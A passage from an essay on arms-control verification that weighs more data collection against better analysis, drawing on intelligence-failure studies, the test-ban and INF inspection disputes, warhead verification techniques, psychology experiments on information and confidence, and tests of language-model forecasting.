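Analysts could also narrow the search beforehand. If they work out that a hidden plant needs a certain supply of power and water, and only 500 sites have it, the survey will produce about five false leads, and more than a quarter of its leads will be real. But this works only if both hidden plants are among the 500. Dewey blamed a similarly narrow search for the late discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar. A state that learns the search criteria can also build a plant that doesn't meet them, even if that costs more.

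### Why method may not cure failure

In *Analysis, War, and Decision: Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that organisational reforms can't prevent major failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms weaken over time. He saw many sources of error as dilemmas with no solution. Dujmovic (2007), reviewing Betts's later book *Enemies of Intelligence* for the CIA's journal, lists some of them. Analysts who take longer to get things right may report too late to be useful. Specialists know more than generalists but may miss what a newcomer would see. Betts expected better analytic procedures to bring marginal gains.

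Betts also wrote, in a passage that Kitchens quotes in *Crisis and Intelligence*, that the most crucial mistakes had come most often from the decision makers who used intelligence, occasionally from analysts, and seldom from collectors. This fits Dewey's complaint that Washington caught Moscow in violations and then imposed almost no penalty. If Betts is right, neither more satellites nor better analysts would have helped much with that problem.

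Betts does not always favour analysis over collection, however. According to Dujmovic, he thought the main intelligence failure before the attacks of 11 September 2001 was that too little unambiguous information was collected. He also held that analysts can reason well and still be wrong. "Unambiguous information" is close to what Heuer meant by diagnostic evidence, so Betts and Heuer agree about what a verifier should want. Heuer's procedure can help a verifier decide what evidence to look for, but a determined opponent may prevent the verifier from finding it.

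Robert Jervis, another political scientist, conducted post-mortems on American analysis of Iran before the 1979 revolution and of Iraq before the 2003 war. Defense Media Network recounts that analysts of Iran assessed conditions inside the country but didn't appreciate how hard President Carter's administration was pressing the shah not to use force. More careful reasoning about Iranian politics would not have supplied that fact about their own government. In a 2010 book on both cases, Jervis argued that better analysis would have made the Iraq estimate less certain but probably would not have reversed it. That is a smaller gain than many reformers promise, but it would still have been worth having, since a government that is 60% sure of a violation may act differently from one that is 95% sure.

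The 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours shows how people can defeat a good procedure. Jack Davis, who taught a CIA course on intelligence successes and failures, described the case in an essay introduced by Bruce (2016) in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. American analysts knew that Egypt and Syria were mobilising, but they assumed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had rebuilt its air force, so they read the mobilisation as an exercise or a defensive move. Their supervisor later explained that they had decided not to warn of war until they saw "X". When X happened they waited for "Y", and then for "Z", and by then the war had begun.

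Heuer's last step, naming in advance the signs that would change the verdict, is supposed to prevent this. These analysts had named their signs, but when the signs appeared they chose new ones. Davis believed that warning people about their biases doesn't protect them, but he valued structured methods as insurance. He admitted that it took him some 20 years to appreciate them fully.

Waiting for more information did harm in 1973. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2015), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an analyst's choice between alerting a decision maker now and waiting for a clearer picture. Much of the evidence for Betts's pessimism comes from warnings of war, where the analyst may have hours or days. A treaty verifier usually has longer, because building a missile force or an enrichment plant takes years. Methods like Heuer's may therefore do better in verification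 than in warning, though analysis can still be too slow, as Humphrey complained about the SS-19.

### Treaty questions that more data can settle

Heuer thought more data could improve what he called data-driven analysis. In this kind of analysis, analysts agree on how to interpret the data, so the accuracy of the answer depends on how accurate and complete the data are. His example was judging whether a military division is ready for combat, for which the rules are fairly well established. In conceptually driven analysis, analysts have no agreed model, so they fill the gap with assumptions that they may not notice, and two of them can reach opposite conclusions from the same reports. He thought the answer then depends at least as much on the model as on the data.

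Several treaty questions are data-driven in this sense, such as how many missiles stand at the declared bases, whether a missile flew further than 500 kilometres, and whether the uranium that left a factory, plus what remains, equals the uranium that went in. Better measurements and more frequent inspections should improve the answers to these questions, and Heuer would largely agree with Dewey on them. Other questions are conceptually driven, such as what a guarded building is for or whether a government intends to break its promise.

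In the case of the Russian 9M729 missile, measuring each flight was data-driven, but working out what the two series of tests meant together was not.

A question limited by analysis can become one limited by collection. Once scientists agree on how an underground explosion differs from an earthquake in seismic records, extra seismographs become much more valuable because analysts know how to interpret the data. Negotiators can achieve something similar with a treaty's counting rules. If every missile of a certain type counts as carrying ten warheads, whatever is actually on board, inspectors only need to count missiles. The drawback is that a missile loaded with twelve still counts as ten.

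Heuer's distinction doesn't fit undeclared sites well. The verifier lacks data, so Dewey's argument for wider coverage applies. But the verifier also has to decide where to search, and for what, based on assumptions about how a state would hide a plant. If those assumptions are wrong, extra satellite time will mostly produce more images of the wrong places.

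## The case for limiting what is collected

A third view is that the amount of access is a term of the agreement, and a verifier that asks for too much may get no agreement at all. Dewey, who wanted more inspectors, and Heuer, who wanted better questions, both wrote as if the verifier decides how much data it gets. That is roughly true of satellites, but the other side has to let inspectors in, and it will wonder what else they might see.

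If a rival would accept a garbled source but refuse the full one, the garbled source is worth more. This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, under which a garbled source is never more valuable than the full source to a decision-maker who can have either.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from a puzzle. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals that limited their arms together could keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for why they seldom do is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wants others to believe it can let them look wherever they like. Their own explanation has five steps:

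1. Both sides would gain from a deal, since arming and responding to a rival's arming are expensive.
2. A state will keep the deal only if the other side is likely enough to catch it cheating. This is the transparency requirement, and it rises if the state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming.
3. If satellites and spies already meet the requirement, the two sides can sign without inspections.
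4. If they don't, the state has to open itself up, and inspectors who come to look for one weapon may also learn how to attack the base.
5. Past a certain level of openness, the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. This ceiling is the security requirement. If it is lower than the level in step 2, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman derive a condition for step 2. Without their discount on future gains, a state keeps the deal if

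[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race, G is the cheat's gain from having the new weapons, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is what a cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

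Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitors need at least a 44% chance of detection. If the state has more expertise and λ is 0.15, they need about 76%. Suppose also that any inspection scheme with more than a 60% chance of detection would expose too much. The less expert state can sign a deal with a detection rate between 44% and 60%, but the more expert state can't sign any deal. A scheme with a 90% chance of detection would be the best at catching cheats, but it would expose too much for either state to accept.

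Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm. They concede that deals become harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state may keep its promise and be punished anyway. They also treat the money spent on monitoring as negligible, so the main drawback of collection in their account is that it exposes the monitored state.

Their best evidence comes from British government papers of the 1920s and 1930s. The Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to count warships, since nobody could hide a battleship under construction, and the naval treaties of the period limited large ships without inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, because a country could quickly turn civilian factories and conscripts to war. Inspectors had done this work in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused to have them at home because it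 wanted to hide weakness rather than a violation. The Admiralty feared they would find that some stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which might have made France doubt Britain's guarantee to defend it against Germany.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. The later SALT I agreement needed no inspectors because satellites could by then count silos. It limited launchers instead of missiles because those were what the satellites could see.

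Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, though that figure includes all arming in races where the trade-off appeared, not just the arming it caused. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that sharing information safely matters only once both sides are open to a deal, and today they don't seem to be.

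### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is harsher for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work has been applied to AI in War on the Rocks, use two properties to describe the difference. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Low distinguishability means inspectors need more access, and high integration means each visit exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

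Satellites can do most of the monitoring of missile silos, which are easy to recognise and stand apart from other facilities. Weapons work in biotechnology is harder to recognise and to separate from civilian work. War on the Rocks notes that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the plant around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, although disputes over export controls and biodefence also helped to sink the negotiations for one.

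Other technologies are difficult to verify in only one respect. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so safeguards inspectors have to get close. But nuclear plants are fairly isolated from a country's other forces and industries, so inspectors learn little else there. Ships are widely used in both trade and war, but a battleship is easy to tell from a freighter.

A technology's position can change, as it did for satellites. Early satellites had narrow and fairly obvious purposes, but by the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the talks failed. An article in War on the Rocks places the computing clusters that train AI models somewhere between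 missile silos and biotechnology.

### Three inspections or seven

The American figure in the early 1963 dispute over test ban inspections had come down from 20 a year. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), that was Washington's standard quota in the early 1960s, based on sampling 20% of the unidentified seismic events in the Soviet Union. That implies about 100 such events a year. Washington reduced the quota to between eight and ten inspections and then to seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

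If the Soviet Union had hidden five tests among 100 unidentified events, 20 random inspections would have had a 68% chance of reaching at least one test. Seven would have had a 31% chance, and three a 14% chance. Inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious events first. Still, on these figures, Washington gave up more assurance by moving from 20 inspections to seven than it would have lost by moving from seven to three.

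The Soviet government worried about what else the inspectors would see. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, often maintained that more than three visits a year would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason to be suspicious, since Burr and Montford find that American thinking on inspection owed much to the hope of opening Soviet society to outside observers.

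Kennedy tried to separate inspection from espionage. In his December 1962 *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963), he offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place. He also tried to clear up a misunderstanding from a conversation held without an interpreter. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to settle for between two and four inspections, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

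In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested an inspection quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly. A contemporary newspaper report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, gave the figure as 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year. But on 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three a year. The treaty signed three weeks later banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

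This outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the three governments banned what they could monitor from a distance and left out the tests that required inspectors. But the number of visits wasn't the only obstacle. The two sides had also not agreed on how an inspection would work, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing anyway, which the treaty let them do underground.

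### Anywhere, at any time

In the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States asked for something close to what Dewey wanted, with inspectors allowed to enter nearly any missile-related site at any time. Coe and Vaynman date the proposal to the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, but the press reports they cite about the resulting dispute in Washington are from 1987. By then American officials had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories.

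In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman document why Washington retreated. Officials feared that the visitors would learn about stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. The CIA advised dropping on-site inspections altogether. People in the debate nicknamed the inspection plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the cereal. William Burns, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress in 1988 that such inspections put American security at unnecessary risk. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote that greater certainty about the other side requires measures that endanger one's own secrets.

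Washington had sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. This stopped working when Moscow became more willing to accept them. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering access inside missile factories, while the Americans wanted inspectors to stay at the gate. The Soviet political leadership had concluded that inspections would mostly embarrass its own military. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, it overruled the head of the General Staff, who had warned that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe.

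The main technical problem was that one Soviet factory made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory's exit that could measure the second stage without anyone opening the canister. This measurement could distinguish the missiles while revealing little else. Even so, Moscow later accused the Americans of collecting images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

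### How much detection is enough

American officials understood that the Soviet Union would still be able to hide some violations under the INF rules. To accept that, they needed a standard for how much detection was enough. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, had given the usual definition of "adequate" verification to the Senate at the SALT II hearings. Under that definition, verification was adequate if the United States could identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to respond.

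Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to President Reagan, used almost the same test when he defined "effective" verification for the Senate during the INF hearings. He said the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Neither definition requires a verifier to catch every breach.

Under either definition, a faster response can make up for less collection. Suppose a violation takes 24 months to become dangerous, and monitors have an 8% chance of noticing it each month. If the response takes 12 months, monitors have 12 months to notice the violation and a 63% chance of doing so. If the response takes 18 months, the chance falls to 39%. If the government prepares in advance and needs only six months to respond, the chance rises to 78% without collecting more data.

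At the start of the 1960s, Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in his *Foreign Affairs* essay "After Detection—What?" that a potential violator fears the victim's reaction more than discovery itself. A government that detects a breach still has to convince its public and pay for a military response, so it may be tempted to look away. Dewey and Katz made the same complaint about Washington, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) still makes it.

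If Iklé is right, access isn't worth much of a concession when nobody will act on what inspectors find. But governments find ambiguous evidence easier to ignore, and narrow access will probably leave inspectors with ambiguous evidence more often.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

The trade-off is especially severe if a treaty requires states to dismantle nuclear warheads. Inspectors need to know that an object is a real warhead and not a dummy, but a detailed enough radiation measurement could also reveal the warhead's design.

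One solution is an information barrier, equipment that makes the measurement but shows inspectors only the part they need. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a proof of concept, described in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. Each isotope absorbs neutrons at characteristic energies, so the energy spectrum of a neutron beam that has passed through an object reveals what the object contains. Earlier systems recorded the full spectrum, but this one counts neutrons only in a few chosen energy ranges. It also uses simple analog components, which both sides could presumably check more easily than software.

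An information barrier deliberately garbles a measurement, in Blackwell's sense. Ideally, its output would be very strong evidence of whether a warhead is real or fake, but no evidence of which design a real warhead has.

Another approach borrows the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a version for warheads. With film, as *ZKPs* (2020) describes it, the check works roughly like this:

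1. The host presents a reference warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine, and another object that it claims is identical.
2. In private, the host exposes two films to the negative of the image that the warhead would produce, and seals each film in a box.
3. The inspectors choose which box goes with which object.
4. Radiation passes through each object and adds a positive image to the negative. If the object matches the film, the film comes out a uniform grey.

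A uniform grey film contains no picture of the warhead. A host with a fake could prepare one film to match it, but would have to guess which film the inspectors would put behind the fake. Its chance of escaping detection would be one in two in a single round and about one in 1,000 over ten rounds.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that used neutrons and non-electronic detectors to compare objects without ever acquiring data about them. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a measurement that takes less than an hour and could reveal to inspectors at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and a filter that disguises it. The study focused on the plutonium parts of a dismantled weapon. It used a large research facility for convenience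 and for its precise neutron beam, but smaller neutron sources may also work.

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) raises the unresolved problem that warheads of the same type may vary. Honest hosts will fail a comparison that is too strict, while a good fake may pass one that is too loose. Identical dummies will also pass if the reference is itself a dummy, so inspectors might want to choose the reference themselves from a deployed missile. No such check can find a warhead that the host has not presented.

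### Shelter for cheaters

One objection to limiting collection is that a rule protecting secrets also protects any violation hidden among them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the kind of explosives a nuclear bomb needs. Coe and Vaynman reply that easy access to those bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, so Iran might have refused any deal that included it.

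Both open and closed societies can also use secrecy as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, according to which the United States passed up routine inspections of Russian facilities in the 1990s, primarily to protect its own biodefence work.

Limiting a check can make a refusal stronger evidence of cheating, though. Suppose that 90% of cheating states would refuse an intrusive inspection, but so would 50% of honest states with secrets to protect. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raises the probability that a state is cheating from 5% to only about 9%. If the check reveals only whether a state is complying, honest states have little reason to refuse it. If only 5% of them refuse, and 90% of cheating states still do, the ratio is 18 and a refusal raises the probability from 5% to about 49%.

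This works only for places that inspectors know to ask about. Coe and Vaynman's model uses a single probability of detection, but a country that knows where inspectors can't go will do its cheating there. Limited access is therefore safest when a country must do something in the open to benefit from a violation. A country that secretly built SS-20s would eventually have to train crews and probably test the missiles, which satellites and radars might detect. Someone growing a biological agent in a closed laboratory may never have to do anything that visible.

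## Does more information make judgements more accurate?

Heuer claims that extra information makes experienced analysts more confident but no more accurate, while Dewey argues for more collection. These positions conflict only when analysts already have some information to work with. Psychologists have tested that situation since the 1960s, but their subjects mostly judged horse races, ball games and patients, so applying the results to a treaty requires some care.

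### Confidence without accuracy

Heuer's main example was an unpublished study by psychologist Paul Slovic, who described it in a May 1973 talk to finance researchers. Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020) reproduces part of the talk. Slovic's team chose eight expert handicappers, who predict races from the horses' past records. Each looked through 88 variables, such as the weight a horse would carry, and picked the five they would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. According to the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), the chapter in which Heuer retells the study, the handicappers then ranked the top five horses in 40 past races, without knowing the races or horses. They did this four times for each race, with more variables each time.

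In Slovic's study, eight handicappers judged races as accurately, on average, with five variables as with 40. Three got worse as they received more data, two got better and three stayed level, but all eight became more confident. Their confidence had matched their accuracy well at five variables. Slovic also had them judge races a second time, and they contradicted themselves more often with more data.

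The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. If a handicapper picks the winner a fifth of the time, luck alone will typically move their score over 40 races by about six percentage points, so the rises and falls in individual scores may be mostly chance. The design also favours Heuer's conclusion, because each handicapper received the variables they valued most first. The result therefore applies better to a verifier ordering a tenth photograph of the same fence than to one about to get the first soil sample from a site.

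Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment avoids both problems to some extent. *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (Oskamp, 2013, a reprint) starts from the observation that psychologists who gather material about a person come to think they know that person pretty well. Oskamp gave 32 psychologists a case file in four parts, arranged chronologically rather than by importance. After each part they answered 25 questions about the subject's personality, to which Oskamp knew the answers. Their confidence rose strongly as they read more, but their accuracy hardly improved. The file may not have contained the answers, in which case no reader could have improved much, but the psychologists evidently didn't notice that.

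Extra information can make judgements less accurate. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict professional basketball games from each team's win record and the half-time score, and told half of them the teams' names as well. Across four experiments, the names lowered accuracy because people relied less on the statistics and tended to bet on familiar teams. Fans who knew the names felt more confident, and in an experiment with real bets they earned less money. Blackwell's perfect reasoner could never lose accuracy this way, but an analyst who knows which country a satellite image comes from might, if they give too much weight to the country's reputation and too little to the image. A simple precaution is to have someone assess the image before learning the country, and bring in the country's record afterwards as a starting probability.

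Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. This is a milder conclusion, because accuracy may still have improved somewhat. They suggest that people fail to allow for their own limited ability to use the extra information.

Overconfidence matters even when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose analysts are right about 70% of the violations they report, and a government makes accusations only when the analysts are at least 80% sure. If new reports raise the analysts' confidence to 90% without changing their accuracy, the government will start making accusations, and three in ten will be false.

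Heuer also cited research on medical diagnosis in which students who described their approach as collecting information thoroughly were significantly less accurate than average. This doesn't show that collecting more information caused the errors, since students may order more tests because they are struggling to reach a diagnosis.

### When more information helped

Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, found nearly the opposite. Their subjects estimated a series of similar quantities. Some gave a single best guess, and others gave a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges were too narrow, as they usually are in such experiments. But with more information, people made better predictions and gave wider ranges, so they were less overconfident. With less information, they gave more extreme estimates.

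The type of task may explain part of the difference. Heuer accepted that more data can help with what he called data-driven analysis, and estimating many quantities of one kind is closer to that than describing a stranger's personality is.

People who search longer also tend to judge more accurately when the information is sound. In one online experiment, 183 Americans saw a scatter of objects on a screen for four seconds at a time, as often as they liked, then said which type was most common. Those who looked more often were more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. In case this was only because careful people look longer, the researchers repeated the task with 220 others, randomly assigning each two, five or eight looks. More looks still improved accuracy, but only slightly, and eight looks were no better than five.

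The same researchers then had 200 people predict ten American football games. Before each prediction, people could request up to ten facts about the teams, such as their recent results. People who requested more facts predicted better in the six games won by the team with the better record, but worse in the other four, and by a wider margin. All the facts were accurate, but in those four games they favored the team that lost.

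Nobody can sort cases this way in advance, so the result doesn't justify stopping the search early. It does show what to expect if someone can choose which conclusion the facts support, as a state practising deception can.

### Testing Heuer's method

If extra data often goes to waste, a better procedure for using it ought to help. The best-known candidate is Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts use a matrix to compare explanations against the evidence. Congress made structured techniques of this kind compulsory for American intelligence in 2004, when there was very little evidence that they worked.

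Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, ran a controlled test with 50 British intelligence analysts who had an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to learn and use the method, and let the other half work as they liked. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and the percentage of each tribe that each fact fitted. Bayes' rule therefore gives a correct answer if the facts are independent within each tribe.

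| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Analysts who used the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the others by 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The method did make analysts much better at a skill Heuer cared about, rating how useful each fact was (a correlation of 0.68 with the correct ratings, against 0.17 for the others), but it didn't make their probabilities more accurate.

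The analysts' written work suggests why. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that only 12% of those using the method took account of the tribes' shares of the population, against 52% of the others. The omission matters because someone who applied the 12 facts perfectly but ignored the shares would have put Acanda narrowly first, although it is the least likely tribe. Nine of the 25 analysts using the method picked the right tribe, as did eight of the 24 others who reached a conclusion.

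It is also possible to work out how someone would have done with no facts about the man at all. Simply repeating the population shares gives an average error of 9.5 points, less than half of what the analysts managed with 12 pieces of accurate evidence. (It also names the wrong tribe as the most likely, so the evidence was worth having for anyone able to use it.)

Defenders of the method could reasonably reply that only five of the 25 trained analysts followed its rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation, so the trial tested the method as people use it after a half-day course. They could also point out that the task supplied all four explanations and stipulated that a truth serum had made the man's answers reliable, whereas Heuer's procedure is supposed to help most when analysts might overlook an explanation or someone might be lying. Dhami and colleagues answer that a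 technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That seems too quick, since a tidy problem leaves out the work where the technique might be most useful. Still, its advocates should be the ones who have to show that it helps.

Later tests haven't strengthened their case. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge, in six cases, whether graffiti was the work of a gang. The evidence was vaguer and more lifelike, with background checks phrased as "likely" and informants graded for reliability. Participants who used the method made no more coherent judgements than the others, and they gave weight to evidence that favoured neither explanation. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment could not measure accuracy directly. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment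 in which users of the method treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent. A verifier would make the same mistake by counting two alarms from one faulty feed as separate evidence.

Simple arithmetic on the analysts' finished estimates improved accuracy more than the training did. The British analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% among users of the method and 154% among the rest. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' estimates cut it to 9.

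Much of that gain is mechanical, because averaging pulls estimates towards the middle. Averaging random numbers also reduces their error, and an answer of 25% for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points. But averaging people's estimates also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it can't do for random numbers. Most of the reduction in error came from combining the first two or three people's estimates, and a verifier can get a second and third independent opinion cheaply.

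### Language models with more to read

Researchers can now run similar experiments on language models, using forecasting questions whose outcomes are now known. They usually report a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested language models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi. Each model made forecasts with news reports, market prices, both or neither. On average the models did best with both and worst with neither. They did almost as well with prices alone as with both, although adding news made the results more consistent. A price summarises other people's judgements, so giving a model the price is a little like giving an analyst the average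 of their colleagues' estimates. News helped more with politics than with sport or entertainment.

Yang and colleagues also had a language model grade the forecasters' reasoning on a five-point scale, and human raters broadly agreed with its grades on a sample of 170 forecasts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same at extracting evidence, but GPT-5 scored almost a full point higher at putting the evidence together and made better forecasts. Yang and colleagues infer that once a model can find the evidence, further gains depend mostly on reasoning. This fits Heuer's view, but it rests on comparing a handful of models that differ in many other ways.

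Weaker models can lose accuracy when they read more. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested small models on 500 settled questions, with and without a search of 17.4 million news articles. With search, one model's Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, even though it got slightly better at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. The score worsened because the model's average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, when only 15% of the events happened. The model apparently treated any article on the subject as a sign that the event was coming. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127. When the model read the same articles one at a time and the researchers took the median forecast, its score improved to 0.222.

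As in the tribes experiment, the evidence overrode the starting figure. This would be a serious fault in a model that screened reports of treaty violations, because most suspicious buildings are innocent and innocent buildings generate reports too. Lu and Zhang also found that fabricated articles could shift the forecasts a long way, and that the models were unaffected by who had supposedly published them.

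Other results are mixed. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news sometimes improved models' forecasts and sometimes made them worse, for instance when a model fixated on a rumour. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), small models that read a series of news updates did no better overall than models that read only the latest one, and they often revised their forecasts in the wrong direction. Better instructions don't always help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment in which telling PaLM 2, an older Google model, to use the habits of expert forecasters worked no better than a basic prompt.

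The models in these experiments were either small or, like GPT-5, no longer the strongest available. Newer models may well use extra material better, but these results are a poor guide to how much better. The lesson more likely to last is that a verifier should test an AI analyst with different amounts of evidence, including fabricated evidence, before relying on it.

### From the racetrack to a treaty

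Slovic's handicappers and Hall's basketball fans were predicting events that hadn't happened yet. Chance limits how accurate such predictions can be, and a few good variables may already get close to that limit. Whether a building contains centrifuges is already settled, and the right piece of evidence could make the answer nearly certain. So if extra information doesn't improve accuracy in a forecasting experiment, that is weak evidence that further collection will stop helping at a suspect site.

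Physical measurements also improve with repetition, unlike impressions of a personality. If the errors in n readings are independent, the error of their average falls in proportion to 1/√n. Four independent measurements of the same quality would have halved the 10% uncertainty that Humphrey complained of in American estimates of Soviet missiles, to SALT II's 5% limit. If all four had relied on the same mistaken assumption, the uncertainty would not have fallen, but people would probably have felt more confident in the estimates.

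Feedback is another difference, though it does not always lead to good judgement. Arkes and Kajdasz describe 198 doctors who estimated how well patients' hearts were working just before inserting a catheter that measured it. The doctors' confidence had essentially no relation to their accuracy. Weather forecasters, who learn every day whether they were right, are almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance. Canadian intelligence analysts did far better than the 284 political experts in a well-known American study. Arkes and Kajdasz credit the Canadians' long familiarity with the questions and the review of their judgements by colleagues and superiors. They also think that specific yes-or-no predictions, which events later confirm or refute, help people learn.

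Analysts who measure missiles at declared bases can get this kind of feedback because inspectors can compare their estimates with the missiles themselves, but those judging whether a state has a hidden plant may wait decades for an answer. Heuer's warning about confidence therefore applies most strongly to undeclared sites, where Dewey's argument for more coverage is also strongest. A sensible verifier would extend coverage of these sites but distrust the extra certainty that the added information brings.

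The biggest gap in the experiments on people is that none included an opponent trying to deceive them. The football games come closest, because in four of them the available facts misled the people who looked hardest. A cheating state would try to make that happen every time. More reports through a channel that the state controls could then make judgements less accurate, whereas a new channel that it doesn't control could expose the lie. None of these experiments compared these two ways of adding information.

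On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of Heuer's claim, that with more information people's confidence often rises faster than their accuracy, and sometimes accuracy doesn't rise at all. The evidence does not show that experts generally stop learning after the first few facts, and it gives little reason to think that Heuer's own procedure solves the problem.

### An experiment that would settle more

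A better test would use cases with known answers, a realistic opponent, and equal spending on collection and analysis. Katz's Hiders and Finders, the contest he urged on Washington and never got, could supply the cases. One team would fit out mock sites, some with a banned activity, some innocent and some decoys. The organisers would then assign teams of analysts at random to one of four conditions:

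- a standard package of data
- twice as much data of the same kinds
- the standard package, with the cost of the extra data spent on more analysts, whose independent estimates the organisers average
- the standard package, with the same money spent on data the analysts request after listing the rival explanations

At half the sites, the hiders would know what the sensors could detect. Every team would estimate the probability of a violation, and the organisers would score these estimates and count missed violations and false alarms.

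If Dewey is right, the teams with twice the data will do best, especially at sites the standard package barely covers. If Heuer is right, those teams will be more confident but hardly more accurate, and the teams that choose their own data will do best. If doubling the data helps only when the hiders don't know about the sensors, keeping secret what a verifier can see would help more than adding another sensor.

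The trial would have to be much larger than any so far. Reliably distinguishing 70% accuracy from 80% takes about 290 independent judgements in each condition, and the British trial had 25 analysts in each group, all judging the same man. Mock sites are expensive, so the organisers might start with commercial satellite pictures of real buildings whose purpose has since become known. Language models could replace analysts cheaply in a first run. Unlike Slovic's handicappers, a model can judge the same site with a little data and then with a lot, without remembering its first answer.

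## Nuclear tests: three disputes over seismic records

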